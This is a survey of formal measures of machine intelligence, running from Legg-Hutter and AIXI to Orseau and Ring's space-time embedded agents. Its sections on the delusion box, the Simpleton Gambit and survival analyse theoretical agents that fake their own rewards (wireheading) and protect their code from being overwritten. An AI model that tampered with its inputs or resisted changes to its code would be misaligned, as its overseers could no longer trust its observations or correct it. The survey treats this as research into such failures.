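# Formal measures of intelligence for embedded agents

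## Measures for agents that stand outside their world, 1995 to 2008

A formal measure of intelligence is a mathematical function that takes an agent, such as a program or a robot, and returns a number for how intelligent it is. Psychologists have long had tests that rank people, but a measure for machines has to rank agents that may have different senses, bodies and tasks. The inventors of such measures therefore usually look only at how well an agent does, and define "doing well" in terms general enough to apply to any agent.

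The best-known formal measures of intelligence simplify by treating the agent as separate from its environment, connected to it only by input and output signals. Such an agent is usually called dualistic, or Cartesian, after Descartes' division of mind from matter. Real machines are part of their environment. A robot's program runs on a chip in the same room as the objects the robot handles, the chip has limited speed and memory, and a fall can damage it. A small group of researchers has tried to write measures for such embedded agents. Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence (2012) combines ideas from Shane Legg and Stuart Russell, whose own proposals keep the agent separate from its environment.

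### The loop of action, observation and reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn from rewards. It models this as a loop in which the agent sends the environment an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent acts again. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the loop with a game of two coins. In every round the player guesses whether the toss will bring up 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, which comes up half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices the bias from past tosses and switches to a better guess.

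The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a given step. A policy is a rule that uses the history to give the next action, or a probability for each action. The environment uses the history to give a probability for each possible observation and reward. In this framework an agent is its policy, so two machines with the same policy count as the same agent, even if their internal workings differ.

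The model is very flexible, but it rests on many assumptions that are easy to overlook. The modeller fixes the boundary between agent and environment, and only actions, observations and rewards cross it. The policy is a mathematical function, so its next value is available whenever it is needed, without any hardware in the environment having to compute it. Events lengthen the history that the policy takes as input, but they cannot change the rule that maps histories to actions.

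The agent-environment loop has no direct way to represent an agent's death, which occurs in one of Legg and Hutter's own examples. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Whoever answers yes gets the note, until the thirteenth round, when he shoots anyone who answers yes. Legg and Hutter use the story to argue that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. A modeller can represent the shooting as an endless run of zero rewards, but the dead player's policy then keeps choosing actions.

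Legg and Hutter also place reward outside the agent, although they concede that a universe contains no rewards for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans that interpretation happens inside the agent, as with the pain of a burn. They keep reward external because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but they treat that system as part of the environment for convenience.

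### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, distil a collection of psychologists' definitions into a single informal one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a formula, they have to specify which environments count and how much weight each gets. They include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit the data. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which no intelligence test would accept.

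Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the measure of simplicity here. The complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine, print it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. An irregular string of the same length generally has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The universal prior gives each environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit in the shortest program halves the weight. No allowed program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1.

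The Legg-Hutter measure of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ in the admitted set E. The term V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. That keeps V between 0 and 1 and spares them a discount rate, the parameter with which reinforcement learning usually makes later rewards count for less. The other factor is the weight from the universal prior.

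Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this scale. It gets a lot of reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after each observation would score higher. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program computes K for every input. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition of intelligence and leave building a test for later.

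The policy with the highest score is AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined some years before. Expected reward is linear in the environment, so the weighted sum over all environments equals the expected reward in one composite environment, ξ, which mixes them in the proportions of the prior. AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises expected reward in ξ. At each step it weights every environment that fits the history by that environment's prior probability and by how well it has predicted events so far, then runs through the possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states as a proposition that a policy is optimal under the prior if and only if it has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence.

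Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's first place is weak evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that the measure is right. AIXI is also impossible to run, since it needs K. And having the highest average score does not make an agent the best in any particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with much knowledge about Earth do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

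### How the reference machine decides the ranking

The weights depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B expects 0.5 and 1.0. A's score is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2, or about 0.119, and B's is about 0.094. On a different reference machine, where the first environment needs 5 bits and the second 3, A's score is about 0.053 and B's is about 0.141.

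| Reference machine | Weight of environment 1 | Weight of environment 2 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (3 and 5 bits) | 0.125 | 0.03125 | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| Second (5 and 3 bits) | 0.03125 | 0.125 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

Neither the agents nor the environments have changed, and the winner has.

Changing the reference machine changes all complexities by at most a constant, because any universal computer can simulate any other using a translating program of fixed length. In the prediction of long sequences, this constant adds only a limited number of errors. In Υ, however, a constant number of bits becomes a constant factor on the weights. Two bits change a weight by a factor of four, which was enough to reverse the ranking above. Legg and Hutter were aware of this weakness and proposed keeping the reference machine simple. They expected the choice among simple machines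 to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

The problem is worse than that proposal suggests. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment, there is a reference machine on which that environment determines nearly the whole score. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" computes the chosen environment. Programs that begin with between one and n zeros and then a 1 never halt. Any other program must start with n + 1 extra zeros and then runs as it would on an ordinary machine. The chosen environment now has weight 1/2, and all the others together have less than any small number ε if n is large enough. Every agent's score is therefore half its reward in the chosen environment plus something below ε. In the toy case, a machine built around the first environment gives A roughly 0.45 and B 0.25, and one built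 around the second gives A 0.1 and B 0.5. An n of 7 is enough for an ε of 0.01, and it lengthens all the other programs by only eight bits.

Hibbard also tried weighting environments equally, using a finite collection in which all environments have the same number of internal states and never return to a state they have left. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because the past carries no information about the future. A measure that ranks agents therefore needs some bias towards predictable environments, and the dispute is about which bias. Hibbard also doubted that short programs deserve the most weight. He observed that Occam's razor favours short answers, but the programs in Υ serve as questions, and longer ones are harder. He suggested writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and setting a minimum and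 a maximum program length, so that a few tiny environments could not dominate and the collection would look more like the physical world.

Hibbard's theorem concerns the scale, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine can also ruin the agent, since AIXI needs a universal prior to act. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy, such as "do nothing". It adds an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture ξ while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. This environment has a weight of 1/2, and the usual mixture has a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, both components predict the same observations with the same probabilities, so no experience can change the odds between them, which stay at 1 to ε. The expected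 future reward after a departure is therefore below ε, and AIXI will keep following the policy as long as the policy's own expected future reward is above ε.

An AIXI with an unlucky prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior. The measure can also be chosen to give AIXI a low score without changing AIXI's prior. If it gives enough weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action for ever and rewards every other first action, AIXI scores almost 0 while the best agents score almost 1. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine by which it scores within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The construction depends on permanent punishments, and they note an exception for a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to where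 it was. In these environments the Bayesian agent converges to the best possible performance, provided that it also looks far enough ahead.

Nobody has managed to define a "natural" machine, so these machines cannot be ruled out as unnatural, though Leike and Hutter agree that they are. Markus Müller tried to settle the matter with a distribution over machines, based on how long a program each needs to simulate the others, and found that no such distribution exists. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some standard machine simulate each other with short translating programs, but then the standard machine has to be chosen. This requirement may also exclude few machines, since by Leike and Hutter's figures a machine with a dogmatic prior for an ε of 0.01 can simulate the ordinary one with a 7-bit translator.

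Legg and Veness (2011) gave a more practical reply in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They estimate Υ by drawing random programs in a very small language, which originally had eight symbols, running each as an environment for at most 1,000 computation steps per cycle, and averaging the agent's rewards. They accept Hibbard's worst case. With ordinary learning algorithms and a fairly natural reference machine, they expect the choice of machine to matter, though perhaps not so much as to make a useful test impossible. This expectation concerns typical cases, so it does not conflict with theorems about the worst case. They add that a complex reference machine, if one is used, should resemble the real world, which is close to Hibbard's eventual view.

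Legg and Veness also maintain that AIXI would score high on any machine if it could first train on sample environments. A participant in *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objected to this kind of remedy, arguing that an agent with a good prior explores without being forced to, while a bad prior may include environments that training cannot rule out and that cause disaster later. The objection seems right to me, at least for training of fixed length, because such training gives no evidence of a punishment that begins only after it ends.

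Leike and Hutter's preferred repair is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance converges to the optimum whatever the reference machine. They have doubts about this standard, though, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap, where the best available reward is low and easy to get, and because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The repair also changes only the agent's behaviour, so somebody still has to choose the reference machine that sets the weights in Υ.

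### Bounded optimality

The Legg-Hutter measure has a reference machine that fixes the weights of the environments, but no machine that runs the agent. Legg and Hutter left it out on purpose. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition of intelligence need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines are intelligent. Under this measure, a gigantic look-up table therefore scores as high as a clever algorithm with the same outputs. Leike and Hutter show that, with discounted rewards, a table that stores AIXI's actions for enough initial steps can score arbitrarily close to AIXI.

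In 1995 Russell and Subramanian had taken the opposite view in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A perfectly rational agent picks the best action at every instant, but in any non-trivial environment the moment to act passes before the agent can work out which action is best. They give the example of a chess program that searches the game to the end, which would find the right move but lose on time.

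Their definition starts from a machine M with a finite set of programs it can run. At each time step, M takes the program, its internal state and the latest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action. If the program has not reached a decision by then, M produces a null action or repeats the previous one, depending on the program's design. The world keeps changing while M computes. Each program therefore produces a definite pattern of behaviour, including delays, and the definition excludes behaviour that no program on M can produce in time.

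The designer supplies a set of environments, a probability for each, and a utility function that scores the whole sequence of states an environment goes through. A program's value is its expected utility over the set. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest value of any that the machine M can run. Such a program always exists because a machine with limited memory, such as an eight-megabyte computer, can hold only finitely many programs.

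The best program need not be the one that computes the best action. Russell and Subramanian consider three decision procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds. The third procedure would be the best choice without a deadline, but here it finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone has an expected quality of 0.21. Running the second alone has an expected quality of 0.25, because it finishes in time with probability 0.5. Running all three in order and using the best result available at the deadline also has an expected quality of 0.25.

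Like Υ, bounded optimality depends on a choice of environments and probabilities, but the choice is explicitly part of the designer's problem, and nobody claims that it is universal. The definition accounts for limits on computation but still separates the agent from its environment. M is a fixed interpreter, and the environment's next state depends on its current state and the agent's action, so no event in the environment can slow M down, overwrite the program or corrupt its internal state except through the observations it receives.

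### What "embedded" means

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in, so the world's processes run it and can change it. The model does not specify a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world; where the agent ends is a fact about the world that may change. The agent's actions are effects of one part of the world on another. The computation that selects them also happens in the world, where it follows the same laws as everything else and takes time and memory. Other processes can rewrite the agent's program and its physically stored record of the past.

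The difference is clearest when an agent dies. The environments in Leike and Hutter's paper may stop producing observations, and they note that this can be read as a chance that the agent dies, though they use it as a technical device and their argument does not depend on that reading. Even on that reading, only the inputs stop, and the policy stays the same. When an embedded agent dies, the world changes so that no part of it carries out the policy any longer. A measure for embedded agents therefore has to start from something that can be put into a world, such as a program in a stretch of memory, and let the world determine what happens to it. It cannot take a policy as given and measure how much reward it collects.

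## Agents whose code, memory and inputs can be altered, 2011 and 2012

AIXI, the agent that maximises expected reward under the universal prior, has code that never changes, receives observations as the environment sent them, and remembers its whole history correctly. In three papers, Laurent Orseau, then at AgroParisTech in Paris, and Mark Ring, at the IDSIA institute in Lugano, dropped these assumptions. They first let the agent rewrite its own code, then let it tamper with its observations and let the environment overwrite its code, and finally let the environment overwrite its memory. They studied how an agent with unlimited computing power would behave under these conditions, rather than proposing a measure of intelligence, and found that much depends on the agent's utility function.

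### Four utility functions

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau define four agents as variations on AIXI's formula. They replace the reward with a utility function that scores the history, and a horizon function sets how much the utility at each future step counts. The agents differ only in these two functions.

| Agent | Utility at a step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
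| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Every step up to m steps ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All future steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation; otherwise 0 | Every step up to m steps ahead, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior weight of the environments that still fit the history | Only the step m steps ahead |

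The reward-seeking agent with the usual universal prior is AIXI. The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility when an observation rules out environment programs that would have produced something else. For example, if four equally weighted programs fit the history and the next observation contradicts two of them, the remaining weight halves and the agent's utility rises. This agent therefore prefers actions whose results it cannot predict, unlike the prediction-seeking agent, which prefers a predictable world.

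### An offer to trade intelligence for reward

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent modify its own code and let the environment read that code but not change it. The environment can therefore reward the agent for changing its code. Orseau and Ring call one such offer the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get more reward than any other course of action would bring, but only if it turns itself into a program that can do nothing except repeat some default action.

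A reward-seeking agent that believes the offer accepts it. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per step over the next 100 steps, or 60 in total, and the environment offers it the full 100 if it becomes a simpleton. The agent should accept if it thinks the offer has more than a 60% chance of being genuine, even if it would get nothing should the offer prove false. If it has misjudged the offer, it cannot undo the change, because the program that could have noticed the mistake is gone.

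The environment has to offer the other agents something else. A goal-seeking agent accepts if the simpleton will reach the goal sooner than the agent could, since the goal counts only once and the agent has no use for its intelligence afterwards. A knowledge-seeking agent accepts if the environment will release more information to a simpleton than an active agent could extract. The prediction-seeking agent is hard to persuade, because the universal prior makes only a limited number of errors in any computable environment, and an agent that has already learned its environment has few left to avoid. These conclusions are informal arguments from the utility functions, not theorems, and Orseau and Ring describe their comparison of the agents as a discussion.

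The gambit matters for measuring intelligence because an agent that accepts it obtains more total utility but is left with a simpleton's program one step later. Under a score based on expected total reward, like Legg and Hutter's, that agent still ranks above one that refuses.

Everitt (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that meets both conditions can still accept the gambit, because accepting is the best choice by its current utility function, but this harms designers who wanted a capable machine.

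Unlike an agent in Legg and Hutter's model, a self-modifying agent can die, by changing its code so that it no longer optimises its utility function. Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal. They are still well protected, because the environment cannot write to their code and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment, which Ring and Orseau call an oracle, executes it.

### The delusion box

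In their other paper of 2011, Ring and Orseau first made the agent's code unchangeable again and gave the agent control over its own observations. They split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program d to the box. The box applies d to the inner environment's observation and passes the result to the agent. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. The box represents any way a machine could alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

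The reward-seeking agent uses the box to set its reward to 1, and Ring and Orseau work out when it will do so. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% when r̄ is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the necessary confidence.

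The goal-seeking agent makes the box print the shortest string of observations that satisfies its goal. If the string takes 3 steps and reaching the goal in the inner environment takes 10, the box is the better choice when P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%.

A prediction-seeking agent learns from its errors, and the number of errors it needs to learn an environment is roughly the negative logarithm of that environment's prior weight. The set of all environments with a delusion box has more weight than the single true environment, so the agent needs fewer errors to learn that there is a box than to learn the rest of the environment. Once it believes there is a box, it uses the box to produce a predictable sequence.

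Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently, because observations from the inner environment can help it tell one environment with a box from another, and observations it wrote itself cannot. They make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

The reward-seeking agent needs to fake only its reward, so it can still receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they lose that information. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Ring and Orseau note that this design would not keep an agent from using the box.

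They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument shows only that this agent's utility is hard to fake. Designers usually want a machine to do a particular job, and an agent that seeks whatever it can least predict has no reason to do it.

### Survival

Ring and Orseau then let the environment write to the agent's code as well as read it. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action, a program for the delusion box, and the code it proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run. When the agent evaluates an action, it works out what the new code would do and judges the results by its current utility function.

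A further agent, the survival agent, has a utility of 1 when its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, so by definition it has nothing to gain from the Simpleton Gambit. It has reason to explore, because knowing the environment helps it avoid danger, but in some environments it stops exploring. For example, action 1 may be safe while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never chooses action 0 again, so it will not find out if that action later becomes harmless or useful.

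Ring and Orseau's main claim here is that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves like the survival agent. They argue for this in a special case where the only programs that can run are the original agent and a simpleton that makes the box output 0. The reward-seeking agent can observe the true state of the inner environment and still set its own reward to 1. It therefore gets full reward while its code is intact and none after the simpleton replaces it, so maximising reward and preserving the code require the same actions. They think it reasonable to assume that an agent still learning about its environment will behave similarly.

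The equivalence depends on the special case, because it holds only if any program that might take over earns less reward than the original. If the replacement program instead kept the box's output at 1, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing by being overwritten and would have no reason to defend its code from that change. It is plausible that any replacement would earn less in a dangerous world, where a simple program could not keep the box running for long, but this is an assumption about the world that does not follow from reward-seeking alone.

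Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeking agent to face a conflict, because it needs to see the inner environment to stay safe and the delusion box blocks its view. It may therefore look for a safe state before it uses the box, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may also pursue the real goal if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because information that could keep it alive also causes prediction errors.

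The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it needs its code to choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau argue that it is still not just a survival agent, using a related agent that gets utility 1 whenever an observation surprises it. If a modified agent receives only predictable observations, this agent must stay intact to get any utility, but staying intact does not guarantee that it will be surprised.

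Ring and Orseau present their claims in this paper as statements with arguments, which they say are less rigorous than theorems with proofs. The oracle still executes the code, and the environment still cannot alter the agent's record of its past.

### A memory that the environment can rewrite

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's memory. To study this problem alone, they made the agent's code unchangeable again. At each step, the environment outputs a complete record of past actions and observations, which becomes the agent's memory and may be false. The first agents they consider choose actions as if the record were true.

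They prove that some false records are detectable. A deterministic agent can take the observations in its memory, compute what it would have done at each step and compare the results with the recorded actions. Any mismatch shows that the record is false. They also prove that this check can miss a steadily growing number of changes. Their environment lets the record grow by N steps, cuts off the last N/2, changes the final remaining observation and repeats the cycle. Every recorded action still matches the agent's policy. If N is 10, then after 1,000 steps the agent's record is about 500 steps long and the environment has altered it about 100 times.

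An agent with a reliable watch could detect the missing steps, so Orseau and Ring next consider false records of the right length. Their arguments here are informal. A prediction-seeking agent eventually settles into computable behaviour, which the environment can simulate. The environment can then switch the agent's memory between two false pasts, one where every observation was 0 and one where every observation was 1, and include the right actions in each. The same method works on a reward-seeking agent in environments where it stops exploring. Encryption is not a general defence, because in many environments the agent cannot write to its own memory.

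The knowledge-seeking agent again does better. If its actions were predictable, two environments could differ only in their response to an action it never takes, and it would never learn which one it was in. An earlier result of Orseau's shows that the agent does eventually learn this, so its actions cannot be predictable. An environment can therefore deceive it only finitely many times, though Orseau and Ring admit a gap in the argument, because the environment might turn a genuine record into a consistent false one without predicting any actions.

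Orseau and Ring's third theorem shows that an agent with an unreliable memory may need to act at random. The environment gives no reward in the first two steps and sets the agent's memory to the same state after each. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 for any action other than the agent's second one. Whenever the agent repeats that second action, it gets no reward and the environment restores the same memory state. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it never gets a reward. With two available actions, an agent that chooses at random gets an average reward of 0.5 per step. Orseau and Ring give the average for |A| actions as 1/|A|, but their construction yields 1 − 1/|A|, which agrees for two actions and makes the theorem stronger for more. AIXI is deterministic, so it fails in this environment despite its unlimited computing power.

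### The probability of a memory state

An agent that knows its memory may be false has only its present memory state m to go on, and does not even know how many steps have passed. To choose well, it needs to know which environments are likely to have produced m. Orseau and Ring first consider a passive agent that takes no actions, and propose the probability

ρ*(m) = Σ w(q) · (1/Γ) · Σ γ(t)

where the first sum runs over all environments q, each with prior weight w(q), and the second over the steps t at which q produces m. Each step has a weight γ(t), and Γ is the total of these weights over all steps. An environment therefore contributes more if it has a high prior weight and if it produces m early or often.

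Suppose γ(t) is 2^(−t), starting at step 1, so that Γ is 1. Two environments each have a prior weight of 1/8. One always produces the memory state m, so it contributes 1/8. The other lists all possible memory states without repetition and reaches m at step 5, so it contributes 1/8 × 1/32, or about 0.004. An agent that finds m in its memory should consider the constant environment 32 times as likely as the other.

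The formula favours early steps because equal weights on infinitely many steps would not have a finite sum. The agent therefore has to assume, without evidence, that it is probably young. Orseau and Ring suggest that weighting each step t by 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of t, would come closest to treating all steps equally.

An agent that acts has a harder problem, because to choose an action it must predict what it will do after receiving its next memory state. At that point it will not know which past led to that memory, so it will have to consider every possible one, including what it would have done in each. Past and future choices then depend on each other in an endless regress. Orseau and Ring avoid this by averaging over all possible action sequences of each length, as if every sequence had been equally likely.

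The drawback of this solution is clear in one of their own examples, a "copycat" environment that writes the agent's past actions into its memory. Suppose the memory is a string of 20 ones and there are two possible actions, 0 and 1. Only one of about a million action sequences would produce this string in the copycat environment, so the environment's contribution is divided by about a million. The contribution of an environment that prints ones whatever the agent does is not reduced. Yet if the agent's policy is always to choose 1, the copycat environment is certain to produce the string at step 20. The formula leaves out the agent's knowledge of its own policy, which lets it detect some false records.

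Orseau and Ring say the formula makes it possible to define an optimal policy with equations like AIXI's, but they do not write out these equations or prove that an agent using them would do well. They also suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to memory states. If the environment could alter the code as well, the agent could no longer check its record by recomputing its actions, since a different program might have chosen them. In all three papers, the agent's computation takes place outside the environment and uses up no resources. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed this protection by having the environment compute the agent.

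## Space-time embedded intelligence, the 2012 measure

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring define a score for a string of bits that the environment itself runs. In an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained the idea as a question about a block of memory on a computer or robot in a realistic environment: which initial setting of the bits leads to the best expected future, according to some measure of utility?

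The paper arrives at this by rewriting one equation several times. Each rewriting moves another part of the agent into the environment.

### A program that outputs its own successor

Orseau and Ring start from the Legg-Hutter measure, written one step at a time. If h is the history so far, the value of a policy π from that point on is

V(π, h) = Σ π(a | h) · Σ ξ(o | h a) · [r + V(π, h a o)]

The outer sum runs over the possible actions a, each weighted by the probability that the policy chooses it. The inner sum runs over the possible observations o, each weighted by the probability that the mixture of all computable environments then produces it. The bracket adds the reward r that comes with o to the value of the longer history, which is calculated with the same formula. Like this formula, the later versions all add the gain at this step to the value of everything after it, and average the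 total over what may happen next.

An agent built to maximise this value, such as AIXI, would compute forever and never act. Orseau and Ring therefore add the fixed machine from Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. They describe its limits with two numbers, here called T and L. The machine runs T computation steps between observations and has L bits of memory, shared by the program and its data.

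At step t, the program πₜ reads the latest observation and outputs an action together with the program πₜ₊₁ that will run at the next step. If it does not finish within the limits, the machine outputs default values. The program receives only the latest observation, so it has to write anything it needs to remember into its successor. A program that counts alarms, for example, might contain the number 3 and, at the next alarm, output a copy of itself that contains the number 4. The value is now

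V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(aₜ, πₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋₁) · Σ ρ(oₜ | h aₜ) · [γₜ · u(h aₜ oₜ) + V(πₜ₊₁, h aₜ oₜ)]

The last term uses the successor program because that program, not πₜ, will receive any later utility. As in their earlier papers, a utility function u, here with values between 0 and 1, replaces the reward, and a horizon weight γₜ sets how much step t counts. The weights sum to 1, so no program can score above 1. The world model ρ replaces ξ and gives the probability of each observation.

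The best agent is the initial program π₁ that has the highest value before anything has happened, among those that respect both limits. This definition is not computable, because ρ is a mixture of the same kind as ξ, but the program that satisfies it is computable, since it fits on the machine and finishes in time. Orseau and Ring consider this merger straightforward. They think bounded optimality can reasonably be read as already including self-modifying programs, although Russell and Subramanian do not mention such programs.

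### Space embedding

In the merged version, the environment can neither read nor change the program. Space embedding removes this protection by storing the agent's code and its memory of the past in the environment. Orseau and Ring temporarily set T and L aside and let an outside oracle finish every computation instantly.

As in their earlier study of survival, the program πₜ outputs an action a′ₜ and a candidate π′ₜ₊₁ for the next program, and the environment returns an observation o′ₜ and the program πₜ₊₁ that will actually run. If aₜ stands for the pair that the program outputs and oₜ for the pair that the environment returns, the value is

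V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(aₜ | o′ₜ₋₁) · Σ ρ(oₜ | h aₜ) · [γₜ · u(h aₜ oₜ) + V(πₜ₊₁, h aₜ oₜ)]

This looks almost the same as the merged version, but πₜ₊₁ now comes from ρ, whereas before it came from πₜ.

Orseau and Ring then observe that a′ₜ and π′ₜ₊₁ do not appear as separate quantities in this equation, and that the agent and the environment no longer need a special channel for actions and observations. The environment can read commands from the program's storage and write sensor data to it, so the exchange of programs also conveys actions and observations. For example, suppose a robot's program reserves some bits for a motor command and others for a camera reading. If the candidate program has "turn left" in its command bits, the environment reads those bits, the robot turns, and the next program has the new view in its camera bits.

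Without the separate channel, the history h is just an alternating record of programs and candidates: π₁, π′₁, π₂, π′₂ and so on up to πₜ. The label π′ₜ now means the candidate that πₜ produces. The value becomes

V(h) = Σ πₜ(π′ₜ) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ) · [γₜ · u(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁) + V(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁)]

where πₜ(π′ₜ) is the probability that the oracle, running πₜ, gets π′ₜ as the result.

An agent in this framework can in principle make predictions about its own code, for instance that engineers, who are part of its environment, will update it to work with new sensors. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI, AIXItl (the version of AIXI with limited time and program length) and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine cannot do this even in principle. They acknowledge that a special protocol could let outsiders offer the Gödel machine new code along with a proof that the code is better, but they count this as a restricted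 form of outside modification.

Space embedding also rules out a reward-seeking agent that eventually does as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, some environment reads the agent's code and always gives a reward of 0 to that agent and 1 to all others. Two programs that behave identically could therefore get different rewards because one contains a superfluous line. There can still be a best program on average, but which one is best depends on the weight ρ gives to each environment.

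### Space-time embedding

After this step, only the oracle remains outside the environment. It is responsible for the factor πₜ(π′ₜ), since something has to run πₜ to the end to find out which candidate results. In a real robot a processor does this, and the processor slows down when it overheats and stops when the battery is empty. Orseau and Ring therefore replace the factor with a probability ρ′(π′ₜ | h) that belongs to the environment:

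V(h) = Σ ρ′(π′ₜ | h) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ) · [γₜ · u(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁) + V(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁)]

Only one symbol has changed, but a program no longer has an output of its own. It is a pattern of bits in the world, and the world's laws determine what it becomes. Orseau and Ring stress that the environment itself computes the agent, which means more than running both on the same computer.

The time limit T is now unnecessary, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. If a program needs a million operations but a falling rock hits its processor after a thousand, the program never finishes. The agent may also be able to improve the device that runs it, for example by installing a faster processor. Orseau and Ring note that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine, as originally defined, cannot predict or control such effects.

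Both probabilities in the equation now describe the environment, so nothing is gained by keeping the candidate apart from the program that replaces it. If the processor produces a certain candidate with probability 0.9 and the memory then stores it undamaged with probability 0.8, the probability of both is 0.72. Orseau and Ring multiply the two factors in this way and treat each candidate and the program that follows it as a single new state. With some loose renaming, as they admit, the value becomes

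V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states πₜ. Orseau and Ring still call πₜ a policy, but it is now the state, at step t, of whatever part of the world counts as the agent.

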